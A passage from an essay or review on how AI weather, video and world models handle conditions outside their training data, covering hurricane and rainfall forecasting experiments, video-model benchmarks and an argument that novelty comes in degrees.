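The other storms followed the same pattern, though the errors depended on when the forecast began. When it began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. The predicted intensification then slowed sharply, and pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the opening state was already outside the tropical training range, and the networks predicted that the storm would weaken while the real one was still strengthening. This is reversion, as when a ball enters at 5 units and slows towards 4. A few forecasts reached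 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The control rules out the smaller dataset as the cause, since networks trained with random data removed did about as well as those trained on the full data. The usual tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because all three kinds of network were similarly accurate on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. They also forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that aren't rare.

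Some cyclone paths are rare, though. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather forecast paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Strong storms in other places

The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better there than those whose data lacked them throughout the tropics. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, from both starting points, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the networks trained on the full data for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, but generally did worse. Sun and colleagues think this may be because their training data contained fewer strong storms.

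This transfer is surprising because the input implicitly contains the location. The input for a typhoon includes the coastlines and surrounding weather of the Pacific, and these networks' training data had no very strong storms in that setting.

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa in extratropical cyclones, the large storms of the middle latitudes, but low pressure alone did not help the model. A Category 5 hurricane is in distribution if we look only at the range of pressures worldwide. But an extratropical cyclone gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone gets it from water vapour condensing in rising air and has its strongest winds close to the centre. Wind speed in the tropics also rises steeply as pressure drops below about 1,000 hPa, while low pressure in the middle latitudes often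 occurs with weak wind.

A strong Atlantic hurricane is a good guide to how a strong Pacific typhoon will develop, but a winter storm with the same central pressure is a poor one. A novelty score based on pressure would still rate the winter storm as very similar to the typhoon. Sun and colleagues use the term "dynamical similarity" for the likeness that matters to the forecast, which depends on the whole pattern of variables and how they change together.

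The experiment also shows why a yes-or-no label of "out-of-distribution" is too crude. The model could still make useful forecasts of strong Pacific typhoons when strong storms were removed only from the Pacific training data, but it hardly could when they were removed from all the tropics. Its forecasts also went a few hPa beyond 988 hPa before they stalled. However, Sun and colleagues removed storms from Category 3 upwards and didn't try removing only Category 5, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as the gap from the training data widens. They also tested only one fairly old model, and their expectation that newer ones share the problem is a conjecture.

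### A broken balance near the centre

Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds of a tropical cyclone approximately obey

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, g is the strength of gravity, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this gradient-wind balance.

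The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but the storms FourCastNet forecast didn't within about 200 km of the centre. Networks trained on the full data came no closer to it, within the margin of error, than networks that had never seen a strong tropical storm. So the good forecasts of Hurricane Lee didn't depend on getting this physics right, and the missing balance can't be the main reason the other forecasts failed. Similarly, the networks trained on orbits predicted the planets' motion very accurately without using the law of gravity.

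Newer models may better preserve the relationship between wind and pressure. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) ranked 2025 cyclones by pressure and by wind speed in forecasts from two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. The correlation between the rankings was −0.84 for GenCast and −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, against −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analyses, which combine observations with a physics-based model. The forecast winds were too weak, but they increased as pressure fell almost as consistently as in the analyses. Rank correlation is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, which has to hold at each distance from the storm's centre.

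Sun and colleagues cite evidence that AI weather models learn some real dynamics. Hakim and Masanam gave such a model small, localised disturbances unlike any pattern in its training data, and it predicted the atmosphere's response. Rackow and colleagues found that short-term forecasts remained fairly reliable in a changed climate. Both results are consistent with the hurricane experiment, because a model can respond correctly to a small disturbance of an unfamiliar kind and still fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data.

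However, the evidence on changed climates is mixed. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) altered the starting conditions of the extreme storm behind the 2017 Oroville Dam crisis in California to match a warmer future climate, and used a physics-based simulation as the reference. A model with FourCastNet's design lost almost all of the warmer climate's effect on the storm within 24 hours.

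### Dubai's rain

Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. The event gave researchers a natural test because rainfall in ERA5, averaged over a square 100 km wide around the city, peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm.

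*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts by two AI models. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm, about four-fifths of the way from the old maximum to the real one. Eight days ahead, it still predicted about 41 mm. FuXi, a Chinese model, got the timing and location right five days ahead but predicted less than 33 mm.

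Sun and colleagues think GraphCast more likely learned to forecast Dubai's heavy rain from similar storms elsewhere, which they call *translocation*, than by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai. They found many extratropical cyclones in the training data, between 20 and 50 degrees north, that had the same structure and at least as much rain. Neither the northward wind nor the humidity around Dubai was unprecedented, but their combination was, and it carried far more moisture northwards than at any time in the local training data.

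The evidence for translocation is indirect, because retraining GraphCast without those storms would have cost too much. Sun and colleagues instead calculated which parts of the globe affected its forecast for Dubai over a single six-hour step, and found that they stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This shows where GraphCast gets its inputs, but not which training storms it learned from to forecast heavy rain. FuXi also had similar storms in its training data, so training on them was evidently not enough.

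GraphCast showed no sign of extrapolation. It did poorly on the five heaviest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, even though its training data included some storms that heavy. One reason is that such storms are rare. Another is that neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, which blurs sharp peaks. A model can therefore underestimate a peak for reasons other than drifting back towards its training data.

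If a few relevant examples help this much, developers could supply them. According to Smart Cities Dive, this group at the University of Chicago and New York University found that as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans. The group proposes to get the examples from physics-based models.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested StormGen, a generator of rainstorms, after excluding the 96 most extreme storm periods from its training, including Hurricane Harvey. For each excluded storm, StormGen received the opening rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, then generated 32 versions. Many of them had the extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity that had been excluded. StormGen could have produced these by combining a long duration with a high peak when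 each was familiar separately. Even if this is recombination, it would be useful for flood planning.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Very strong cyclones are rare, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of events. The researchers counted a temperature or wind speed in 2020 as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid point and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land.

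The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, over all the weather of 2020. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near that record.

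Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that this pattern, which looks like reversion, can also come from a perfect forecast of the average. Suppose that on many days the best possible forecast is 38°C, and the real temperatures follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. On days above 40°C, the forecast is too low by about 3 degrees on average, and on days above 42°C, by almost 5. The shortfall grows as the threshold rises, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. The hurricane experiment avoids this problem because every version of FourCastNet forecast the same 20 storms and only some versions failed.

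The choice of reference data might explain why HRES did better, though picking out extreme days doesn't in itself. Following normal practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the two-day forecasts for 2020, using the same reference for every model. On heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the operational analyses were the reference. For the strength of record winds, HRES did best with either reference.

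Newer models that produce an ensemble, a set of many possible forecasts, so far seem to handle record temperatures better than Zhang and colleagues expected. The group had expected them to have the same trouble as older models, since both learn from the same data. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' penalties for heat records were 18% to 34% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and 55% to 62% lower for heat at least two local standard deviations beyond the record. Results for wind were mixed, and one AI model did worse throughout.

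Much of the AI models' growing advantage for heat came from avoiding false alarms, because ECMWF's ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases where the heat did get that extreme, three of the four AI models did worse than the ensemble. The results for cold are more convincing, because all four did better than the ensemble on the extreme records that actually occurred.

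*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than numerical models, in every region and at every forecast length tested. Measurements from weather stations confirmed this, which partly addresses the concern about reference data.

All these records are local. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, notes that an event unprecedented in one place may have happened elsewhere in a global model's training data. A record temperature in Belgium could be ordinary in Spain. The AI ensembles can forecast beyond local records, but that may be translocation again, and it doesn't show how well they would forecast heat that no place on Earth had experienced.

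### DeepMind's cyclone model

The most impressive cyclone forecasts so far come from WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind described in Nature in August 2026. The company's announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), reported that the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind structure were, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2025, the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica.

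AI models had been poor at forecasting storm strength. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe a persistent tendency to make storms too weak. This may be partly due to the training data rather than to reversion alone. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the storms forecast by GenCast and WeatherNext 2 were about as strong as those in ERA5, which are too weak. This was true even though both models had received further training on the stronger storms in ECMWF's operational analyses. WeatherNext Cyclones is also trained on a database of observed storms, which gives it better examples of how strong storms get.

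That database covers nearly 5,000 historical storms, and DeepMind tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. The test therefore shows how well a model can forecast strong storms after training on many others. FourCastNet, when trained on its full data, also did fairly well on a similar test, though it was less accurate. A referee for the Nature paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), asked whether transfer between oceans could also do harm, with patterns learned from the well-observed North Atlantic causing errors in the Indian Ocean. To find out whether WeatherNext Cyclones can extrapolate, researchers would have to retrain it without the strong storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

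## Large video and world models under unfamiliar conditions

Outsiders can't retrain the largest video models with selected data left out, as Sun and colleagues did when they retrained FourCastNet without strong storms. They usually can't find out what data those models were trained on either. *SolarWM* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checked what the makers of 18 other interactive world models had released by August 2026. It found public training data for three, reduced or temporarily unavailable data for three, and none for twelve, including Genie 3.

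Studies of large video and world models use "out of distribution" in a weaker sense than distance from the training data. It may mean that an event departs from everyday routine, that nobody trained the model for the task, or that a scene differs in some chosen way from a matched one. The result of any of these tests doesn't show how close the model's nearest training example was.

### Drawings, surreal pictures and a cat

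Genie 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2024, turns a single picture into a 3D world that a person can explore with a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) gave it a concept artist's drawing of a savanna with small insect-like creatures and floating, jelly-like robots, and it produced a playable scene. They credit this to "out-of-distribution generalization", but they describe the training data only as a large video dataset, so readers can't tell how many cartoons or painted game worlds it contained.

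Still, the model does more than animate a picture. Given a scene of a robot in the woods, it has to make the arrow keys move the robot and not the trees. The announcement includes a few failures among its selected successes. In one, a character who should be snowboarding does parkour, perhaps because video game characters run and jump far more often than they snowboard.

Huang and colleagues released their 1.43 million training clips, drawn from ten datasets, and chose test pictures that they considered uncommon compared with those clips. They used image generators to make pictures with surreal geometry, odd combinations of materials or the look of an illustration. Their model then generated videos from each picture along several camera paths. The style and main objects largely persisted, and the model filled in places that the picture hadn't shown with stairs, rooms or cliffs that suited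 the scene. Some of these videos lasted minutes, although the training sequences lasted five seconds. Starting from real pictures similar to the training data, the model kept a scene recognisable for an hour, 720 times the length of a training sequence.

The evidence for this is a selection of frames, without scores. The SolarWM models started as video generators already trained on other footage, so a novelty score based on the released clips would give only an upper limit on the distance from the training data. The test is also mostly about appearance. Much of the scene stands still while the camera moves, and the researchers had erased people and vehicles from over a third of the released clips. A surreal staircase that stays in place as the camera passes is little evidence of how surreal objects would move.

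*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence, though for a model that analyses videos instead of generating them. The team retrained Wan 2.1, an openly available video generator, to output things like the distance to every point in a scene. One version learned this from only 7,500 computer-generated videos of artificial people. On real driving footage, its distances were off by 6% on average. The group's models also handled real videos of animals, and picked out details as fine as a cat's whiskers.

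Cats were new to the retraining data, but Wan 2.1 had presumably seen many of them in its earlier training. When Wang and colleagues started the network from random values instead of its pretrained ones, it learned almost nothing from the same videos. The model seems to have learned the task from artificial people and the look of animals from its earlier training, then combined the two. Pretraining on video generation also helped more than the alternatives they tried. With similar-sized networks and the same 7,500 videos, the average error in distance across three tests was 12.2% for Wan 2.1 and 15.4% for the best of the others.

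### Tasks that nobody trained for

Google's video generator Veo 3 can do some tasks that have little to do with making films. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video completed the task. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured more closely. In the maze test, a red circle had to slide along white paths to a green circle without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the five-by-five mazes when given ten attempts at each. Its predecessor Veo 2, announced five months earlier, solved 14%.

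Wiedemer and colleagues say that nobody trained or adapted Veo 3 for these tasks, but its training videos may still include people solving mazes. One result does seem to reflect the training data. When they asked Veo 3 to colour in the separate objects in a picture, it did better against a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens are so common in video.

Other results show that the ability was patchy. In puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size, but it scored below chance on reflections and rotations. Guessing would score at chance, so the model was biased towards wrong answers. In the symmetry test, changing the wording of the instruction changed the score by up to 40 percentage points on one set of patterns and 64 on another.

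A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and this may explain some of Veo's success. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably work out the answer from the picture alone.

A video can also reach the right ending by an impossible route. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) reports scores of 66% for Veo 3.1 and 70% for OpenAI's Sora 2 when only the last frame counted, but below 30% for both when the whole video had to be valid. This objection does not apply to the maze result, because Wiedemer and colleagues' program checked the path. A later test, *VGI-Bench* (2026), requires a valid process on 27 tasks, and the best model it covers, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0%. As a model generated a video, the later denoising steps mostly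 refined an early guess instead of correcting it. Even so, solving about half of such tasks is hard to explain if video models only replay familiar clips.

### The elephant on the road

Whether a generated scene is novel depends on the dataset it is compared with, as Waymo's simulated elephant shows. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo (2026), most simulators in the industry learn only from their developer's own road recordings. Waymo says its simulator can show situations its fleet never directly observed because it builds on Genie 3. Besides the elephant, these include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

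Whether the elephant is out of distribution depends on which dataset is meant. It is very unlike anything in the recordings from Waymo's fleet, but Genie 3 learned from what Waymo calls an extremely large and diverse set of videos, which very probably includes elephants, and perhaps elephants on roads.

Waymo's simulator generates pictures and matching readings from lidar, a sensor on its cars that measures distances with laser light. Lidar readings of an elephant may be absent from both datasets, because ordinary videos contain no lidar readings and the fleet apparently never scanned an elephant. The model has to combine the shape of an elephant from the videos with the behaviour of the sensor from the fleet's data. Waymo shows the results but gives no figures for their accuracy.

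### Crashes that end safely

For a driving simulator, what happens next matters more than how unusual the scene looks. Driving datasets contain almost no collisions, and in nearly every dangerous moment they record, the driver brakes or swerves in time. A model trained on them therefore learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that ended safely.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests two such models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam recordings of 100 real crashes. Each model received one frame, taken between 2 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and the path of the car carrying the camera. The models often generated a future without a collision. This is another case of reversion, this time involving an event rather than a speed or a pressure. *ReSim* (2025) had already described "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations" in models that learned only from expert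 drivers. In one of its examples, Vista doesn't follow an instruction to steer off the road.

A single frame doesn't show how fast the other cars are going, so a safe ending may be a reasonable guess two seconds before impact, but it's much harder to defend half a second before.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers who ran the crash test then trained their own model on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and footage from an accident collection. It predicted collisions more faithfully and rarely added them to uneventful drives. Some of those uneventful drives came from the accident collection, to check that the model hadn't simply learned to predict a crash in any footage that looked like the collection's. The result is similar to that of the hurricane experiment, but the comparison is less clean because the new model also trained with extra weight on nearby road users, and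 its accident footage came from the same collection as the test crashes.

### Everyday accidents, cut short

Peddi and colleagues cut 1,487 clips of everyday mishaps at the point of no return, which allows a similar test. Of these clips, 1,373 come from a collection of videos of people's accidents and 114 from recordings of cooking errors. The median length of footage before the cut is only 1.5 seconds for the accidents and 4.7 seconds for the cooking errors. Two people independently chose the cut in 100 clips, and their choices differed by an average of 0.03 seconds.

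For their main comparison, Peddi and colleagues used 510 of the clips and four models, two commercial (Wan-2.7 and PixVerse) and two with public weights (Wan-VACE and Cosmos3-Super). Each model continued each clip twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that included a warning. A language model that can interpret video saw only the footage before the cut and wrote a warning that something was about to go wrong, with the probable consequence. The table gives the share of continuations that showed the same event as the recording, according to human reviewers and to an automated judge.

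| Model | Reviewers, no warning | Reviewers, warning | Judge, no warning | Judge, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Without a warning, the models usually generated a calm continuation. In one clip, the routine movement beside a table continued when there was no warning, but with the warning the generated person fell backwards, as in the recording. Peddi and colleagues think that pretraining biases the models towards routine motion.

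The warning came from the same footage that Wan-2.7 was given. At least in the clips where the warning worked, a language model could anticipate the accident from that footage and Wan-2.7 could depict it, though it seldom did so without the warning. Reversion in these models therefore doesn't always mean that they can't produce the unusual event. FourCastNet seems different, since it had never trained on a strong tropical storm.

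### How far to trust the 62%

The 95% interval for Wan-2.7's 62.2% runs from 46.3% to 77.8%. About 40 clips would give an interval that wide, so the figure is probably based on far fewer decisions than the 510 clips in the sample. Even the lower bound is more than three times the rate without a warning.

The automated judge found almost no improvement, but it is a poor guide to the true rate. Reviewers labelled 141 of 180 clips as showing a different outcome from the recording, so a judge that always gave that answer would be right 78.3% of the time. The judge that Peddi and colleagues chose was right 76.7% of the time. Its agreement with reviewers on this question was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore use it only to rank models and prompts, and it ranks Wan-2.7 with a warning first, as the reviewers do.

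The models also used different amounts of footage. Wan-VACE used up to about 2.6 seconds, but Cosmos3-Super used only the last fifth of a second, which may barely show that a child has begun to stumble. Some of Cosmos3-Super's failures without a warning may come from this missing information.

A more basic problem is that several futures may be plausible. Peddi and colleagues selected only clips that end in a mishap, so, as with the record temperatures, even a perfect model of what usually happens next would miss some of the events. Cutting each clip at the point of no return reduces this problem. But the people who marked that point could step through the recording, and a fall may look unavoidable sooner to someone who knows it happened. Even when a fall is certain, the child might land on the grass or grab a railing.

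A better target than 100% would therefore be how often people predict the recorded event from the same second and a half of footage. Still, 7% to 14% seems low for accidents that have already begun.

### Knowing the event and showing it

The warning didn't always lead to a believable accident. Reviewers found 21.2% of Wan-VACE's clips physically realistic without the warning and only 7.7% with it. For Wan-2.7, the share rose from 45.3% to 57.4%. Peddi and colleagues suggest that Wan-2.7 benefits because it redraws the whole clip instead of adding new frames to the end, so it can spread the change over the transition.

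Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, separated the two abilities more carefully. They built 50 computer-generated scenes in which one event sets off another, such as a collision that knocks an object into a third one, and used a physics simulation to determine the correct outcome. They gave nine openly available models the first frame and one of three texts. The shortest text described only the starting state, the next added the triggering event, and the longest described the main chain of events. With more detailed text, the models were more likely to generate the right events, but the way those events unfolded improved much less.

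With the shortest text, movement in the generated videos overlapped only modestly with the correct area, averaging 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the movement also had to happen in the right frames, the average fell to 0.043. Li and colleagues also altered the scenes by deleting, moving or resizing one object, or changing its mass. A good simulator would change everything that depends on that object and nothing else, but the models did this poorly. Many of the failures the researchers examined had simpler causes. Objects didn't stay consistent, or the expected event never occurred.

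### Matched pairs

In *AxE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also apply the idea of changing one thing at a time, in a much larger test. They collected 1,103 recordings, mostly of people handling everyday objects, plus some of simulated robots, and formed 981 pairs of an original condition and a variant. In one original, a person moves a marker while keeping it wrapped in a towel. One variant has the person remove the marker, another replaces the towel with paper, and a third does both. Twenty models received the first frame and, in most cases, a text instruction. Seven also received the camera's path.

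To score the results, a program turns each video into a list of events, with a start time, an end time and a description for each. It matches a generated event to a recorded one in time if the period they share is at least half of the period they cover together. A language model then decides whether the two descriptions report the same object, action, direction and outcome. With N_r events in the recording and N_g in the generated video, the scores are

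Timing = 2M_t / (N_r + N_g)

Content = S_t / M_t

Fidelity = 2M_j / (N_r + N_g)

Here M_t is the number of events matched in time, S_t is the number of those whose descriptions also agree, and M_j is the largest number that can be matched on both time and description at once. All three scores are multiplied by 100. Suppose a recording has three events and the generated video has four. If three pairs match in time and the descriptions also agree for one of them, Timing is 86 (6/7), Content is 33 (1/3), and Fidelity is 29 (2/7).

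To compare conditions, let f(o) be the Fidelity of the video for an original condition and f(v) that of its variant. Summing over all pairs,

Stability = 1 − Σ|f(v) − f(o)| / Σ(f(v) + f(o))

AxE Score = Fidelity × Stability

Stability is 1 if both videos in every pair score the same, and 0 if one video in every pair scores 0. A single pair with scores of 30 and 10 has a Stability of 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. The table shows the five models with the highest Fidelity, and the best of the models that also receive a camera path.

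| Model | Timing | Content | Fidelity | Stability | AxE Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | 49.71 | 26.16 | 13.01 | 0.55 | 7.10 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 52.92 | 23.72 | 12.55 | 0.54 | 6.79 |
| Kling 4.0 | 49.92 | 24.56 | 12.26 | 0.49 | 5.98 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 52.26 | 23.38 | 12.22 | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| MiniMax H3 | 52.04 | 19.30 | 10.06 | 0.39 | 3.97 |
| AlayaWorld | 32.32 | 13.78 | 4.45 | 0.24 | 1.09 |

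These models often generate an event at about the right time, but it is usually the wrong event. In one video, a marker turns into a second spoon. In another, a hand touches every block in a row instead of pushing the first one.

The scoring seems sound for ranking models. The language model's judgements matched people's on 87% of event pairs, and the rankings of nine models by Fidelity and by human preference had a correlation of 0.90. Measures of visual quality did much worse. Smoothness of motion was nearly identical for the thirteen models without camera paths, even though their Fidelity ranged from 1.48 to 13.01.

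### Does the changed condition matter?

Chance alone could produce the best Stability score of 0.55, so it doesn't show that changing the condition reduces a model's performance by nearly half. If a model scored 24 on a random 55% of videos and zero on the rest, whatever the condition, its average score would be about 13. In about half of all pairs, one video would score 24 and the other zero, and the model's Stability would be 0.55. These figures almost exactly match Wan 3.0's results. Generating each condition several times from different starting noise would show how much of the instability is due to chance.

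The average scores are more informative. Xu and colleagues compared each model's average Fidelity on all the original conditions with its average on all the variants, and the largest gap was 3.2 points, for Seedance 2.5. A gap of that size matters for a model whose Fidelity is about 12, but the main problem for most models is that they do badly on the originals too. Xu and colleagues make this point about the weakest models, attributing their small gaps to a lack of ability rather than to robustness.

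There is also no particular reason to expect the originals to be easier, because an original is only the recording with which the others in its group are compared. It may be no closer to the training data than its variants are. Moving a marker wrapped in a towel, for example, is an unusual task. Hundreds of pairs alter the starting arrangement or the camera view, but only ten alter physical conditions such as friction or mass, so the test provides little evidence about changed physical laws.

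Some of the low scores probably arise because the generated video had to match one particular recording. Xu and colleagues also adapted an existing test, in which a model follows a series of instructions, and added 884 variants of its 289 cases. These cases have no recordings, so the researchers compared the generated events with the instructions themselves. Kling 4.0's Content score was 65.89 on this test, compared with 24.56 on the recordings, and its Fidelity score more than doubled, to 27.80. The tasks also differ, so the rise can't be attributed to the scoring alone, but a video can evidently follow an instruction without matching a particular recording.

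## The argument that novelty is a matter of degree, and the objections to it

Yes-or-no labels have fitted most of the experiments badly, from coloured balls to hurricanes. The general argument against using them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Distance from the training data takes intermediate values.
2. No threshold on that distance is privileged.
3. Performance declines gradually with distance.
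4. So being out of distribution is a matter of degree.

This kind of argument can fail because a quantity can take intermediate values and still have a sharp threshold. Water temperature takes intermediate values, but water at sea level boils at 100°C, and a pan at 60°C is not partly boiling. The argument therefore needs the premises about thresholds and performance to show that distance from the training data has no such threshold.

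### Intermediate distances

There is little doubt that novelty in speed is a matter of degree, since a ball at 5 units is further outside the training range than one at 4.1 and closer to it than one at 40. The same is true of quantities that come only in whole numbers, such as the number of balls. If every training scene has two balls, a scene with fifty is further from the training set than a scene with three.

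The premise that novelty is a matter of degree is less obvious for things that differ in kind. Anyone can define a distance that is 0 for an exact copy and 1 for everything else, but it has no intermediate values. To get meaningful intermediate values, researchers need a good reason to count some unfamiliar things as less unfamiliar than others. For elements, chemical similarity provides that reason, which is why a material containing magnesium could lie close to training data that had none. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable reason for generated landscapes.

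### Privileged thresholds

As stated, the second premise is false for the ball. The program that made the training clips never produces a speed above 4, so 4 is a special value. The threshold in the hurricane experiment was more a matter of choice, because Sun and colleagues could have removed every storm below 980 hPa instead of 988.

However, a network's behaviour need not change abruptly at the edge of its training distribution. With 3 million clips, the fastest training ball probably moves at about 3.999999 units, and nothing in training indicates that faster balls are impossible. A small change in a network's input usually makes a small change in its output, so the network should handle a ball at 4.001 almost the same way as one at 3.999. A better version of the premise is that the model's behaviour doesn't change abruptly at any threshold, which only experiments can establish.

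### Gradual decline

Some experiments show a gradual decline. Kang and colleagues' model improved as they narrowed the gap in the training speeds, and the AI weather models' errors grew the further an event exceeded the previous record. The taxi network is a counterexample, since a single detour usually made it fail.

A smooth average can also hide abrupt failures. Suppose a model's chance of reversing a ball's direction rises steadily from 1% to 99% as the ball gets slower. The average error rises steadily too, but in each clip the ball either reverses or doesn't.

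Performance also need not decline at all. A network that had learned inertia would predict correctly at 40 units, even though that speed would be just as far from the training speeds. The argument needs this premise only if "out of distribution" means "where the model becomes unreliable", and the premise is true of some models and false of others. If the term means "unlike the training data", performance is irrelevant. People who say that a model "fails out of distribution" often switch between the two meanings, which makes the statement sound like an explanation when it may only be a description.

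### Choosing the features

One objection is that the degree of novelty depends on how the researcher describes the data, and two descriptions can give different degrees without either being wrong. Suppose the balls in the training data move at speeds from 1.0 to 4.0 units. Balls moving at 0.2 and 4.8 units are then both 0.8 units outside that range. But if ratios matter more than differences, the slow ball is much further out, because it moves at a fifth of the slowest training speed, while the fast one moves at only 1.2 times the fastest.

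Most yes-or-no tests have the same problem, because a clip can be inside the convex hull of the training speeds but outside the hull of the training pixels. The objection therefore counts against yes-or-no labels about as much as against degrees. Changing from differences to ratios also preserves the order of the balls faster than 4 units, so a ball at 40 is still further out than one at 5. It changes only the distances and the comparison between fast balls and slow ones.

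More drastic changes of description can alter the order too, so researchers have to justify their choice of description by its purpose. One defence is that errors rise with distance in the chosen features. This defence becomes circular if researchers search for features until errors rise with distance, because the third premise is then true by construction. They can avoid this by choosing the features with one set of models and then using them to predict the errors of others.

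### Sharp edges and clear cases

Someone could also object that the training range has a perfectly sharp edge, so being outside it can't be a matter of degree. But a sharp edge is compatible with degrees. A driver is either over the speed limit or not, and can also be over it by 1 mile per hour or by 60. Whether the driver was over the limit may be the more useful fact for a court deciding if they broke the law, but how far over they were is more useful for predicting how badly a crash will end. Similarly, to predict how a video model will perform, it seems more useful to know how far a case is outside the training range than just whether it is outside.

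Another objection is that the boundary is vague but this doesn't matter, because people can still use the label for clear cases. Noon and midnight are different even though dusk lies between them, and a ball at 40 units is out of distribution by any sensible standard. The best reply is to agree, because the argument's conclusion is that being out of distribution comes in degrees, not that the label is meaningless. It would be a mistake to reason that adding 0.001 units never takes a ball out of the distribution, so a ball at 40 must still be in it, because enough small steps add up to a large distance.

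People mostly argue about borderline cases. Waymo's elephant, Dubai's rain and Genie 4's stained glass are all unlike the training data in some ways and probably close to it in others, and the label "out-of-distribution" doesn't help with any of them.

### Worlds that nobody can rank

The most serious objection is that novelty has several dimensions. One generated world might look like an ordinary street, except that dropped objects fall upwards, while another is made of stained glass but objects in it fall normally. It's hard to see what would make one further from the training data than the other.

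The argument that novelty is a matter of degree holds for some pairs of cases but not all. The balls in Kang and colleagues' training clips had speeds up to 4 and radii up to 1.5. A ball with a speed of 6 and a radius of 1.6 is further outside the training range in speed than a ball with a speed of 4.1 and a radius of 2, but less far outside it in size. The data give no basis for ranking one above the other. A ball with a speed of 6 and a radius of 2 is at least as far out as both of them in each respect, so it ranks above both. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

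Researchers can rank every case on a single scale by weighting the dimensions, as Negishi and colleagues did for composition and structure in crystals, but different weights can produce a different ranking. The weights could come from a particular model's errors. If one extra unit of speed increases the error as much as 0.2 extra units of radius, the two can be treated as equal, though only for that model and that task. Being out of distribution is therefore a matter of degree along each of several dimensions, and the question of which world is more novel sometimes has no answer.

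### Combining, exploring and transforming

Some people think that distances, however many there are, leave out the kind of novelty that matters most. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds, which Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, use to assess AI:

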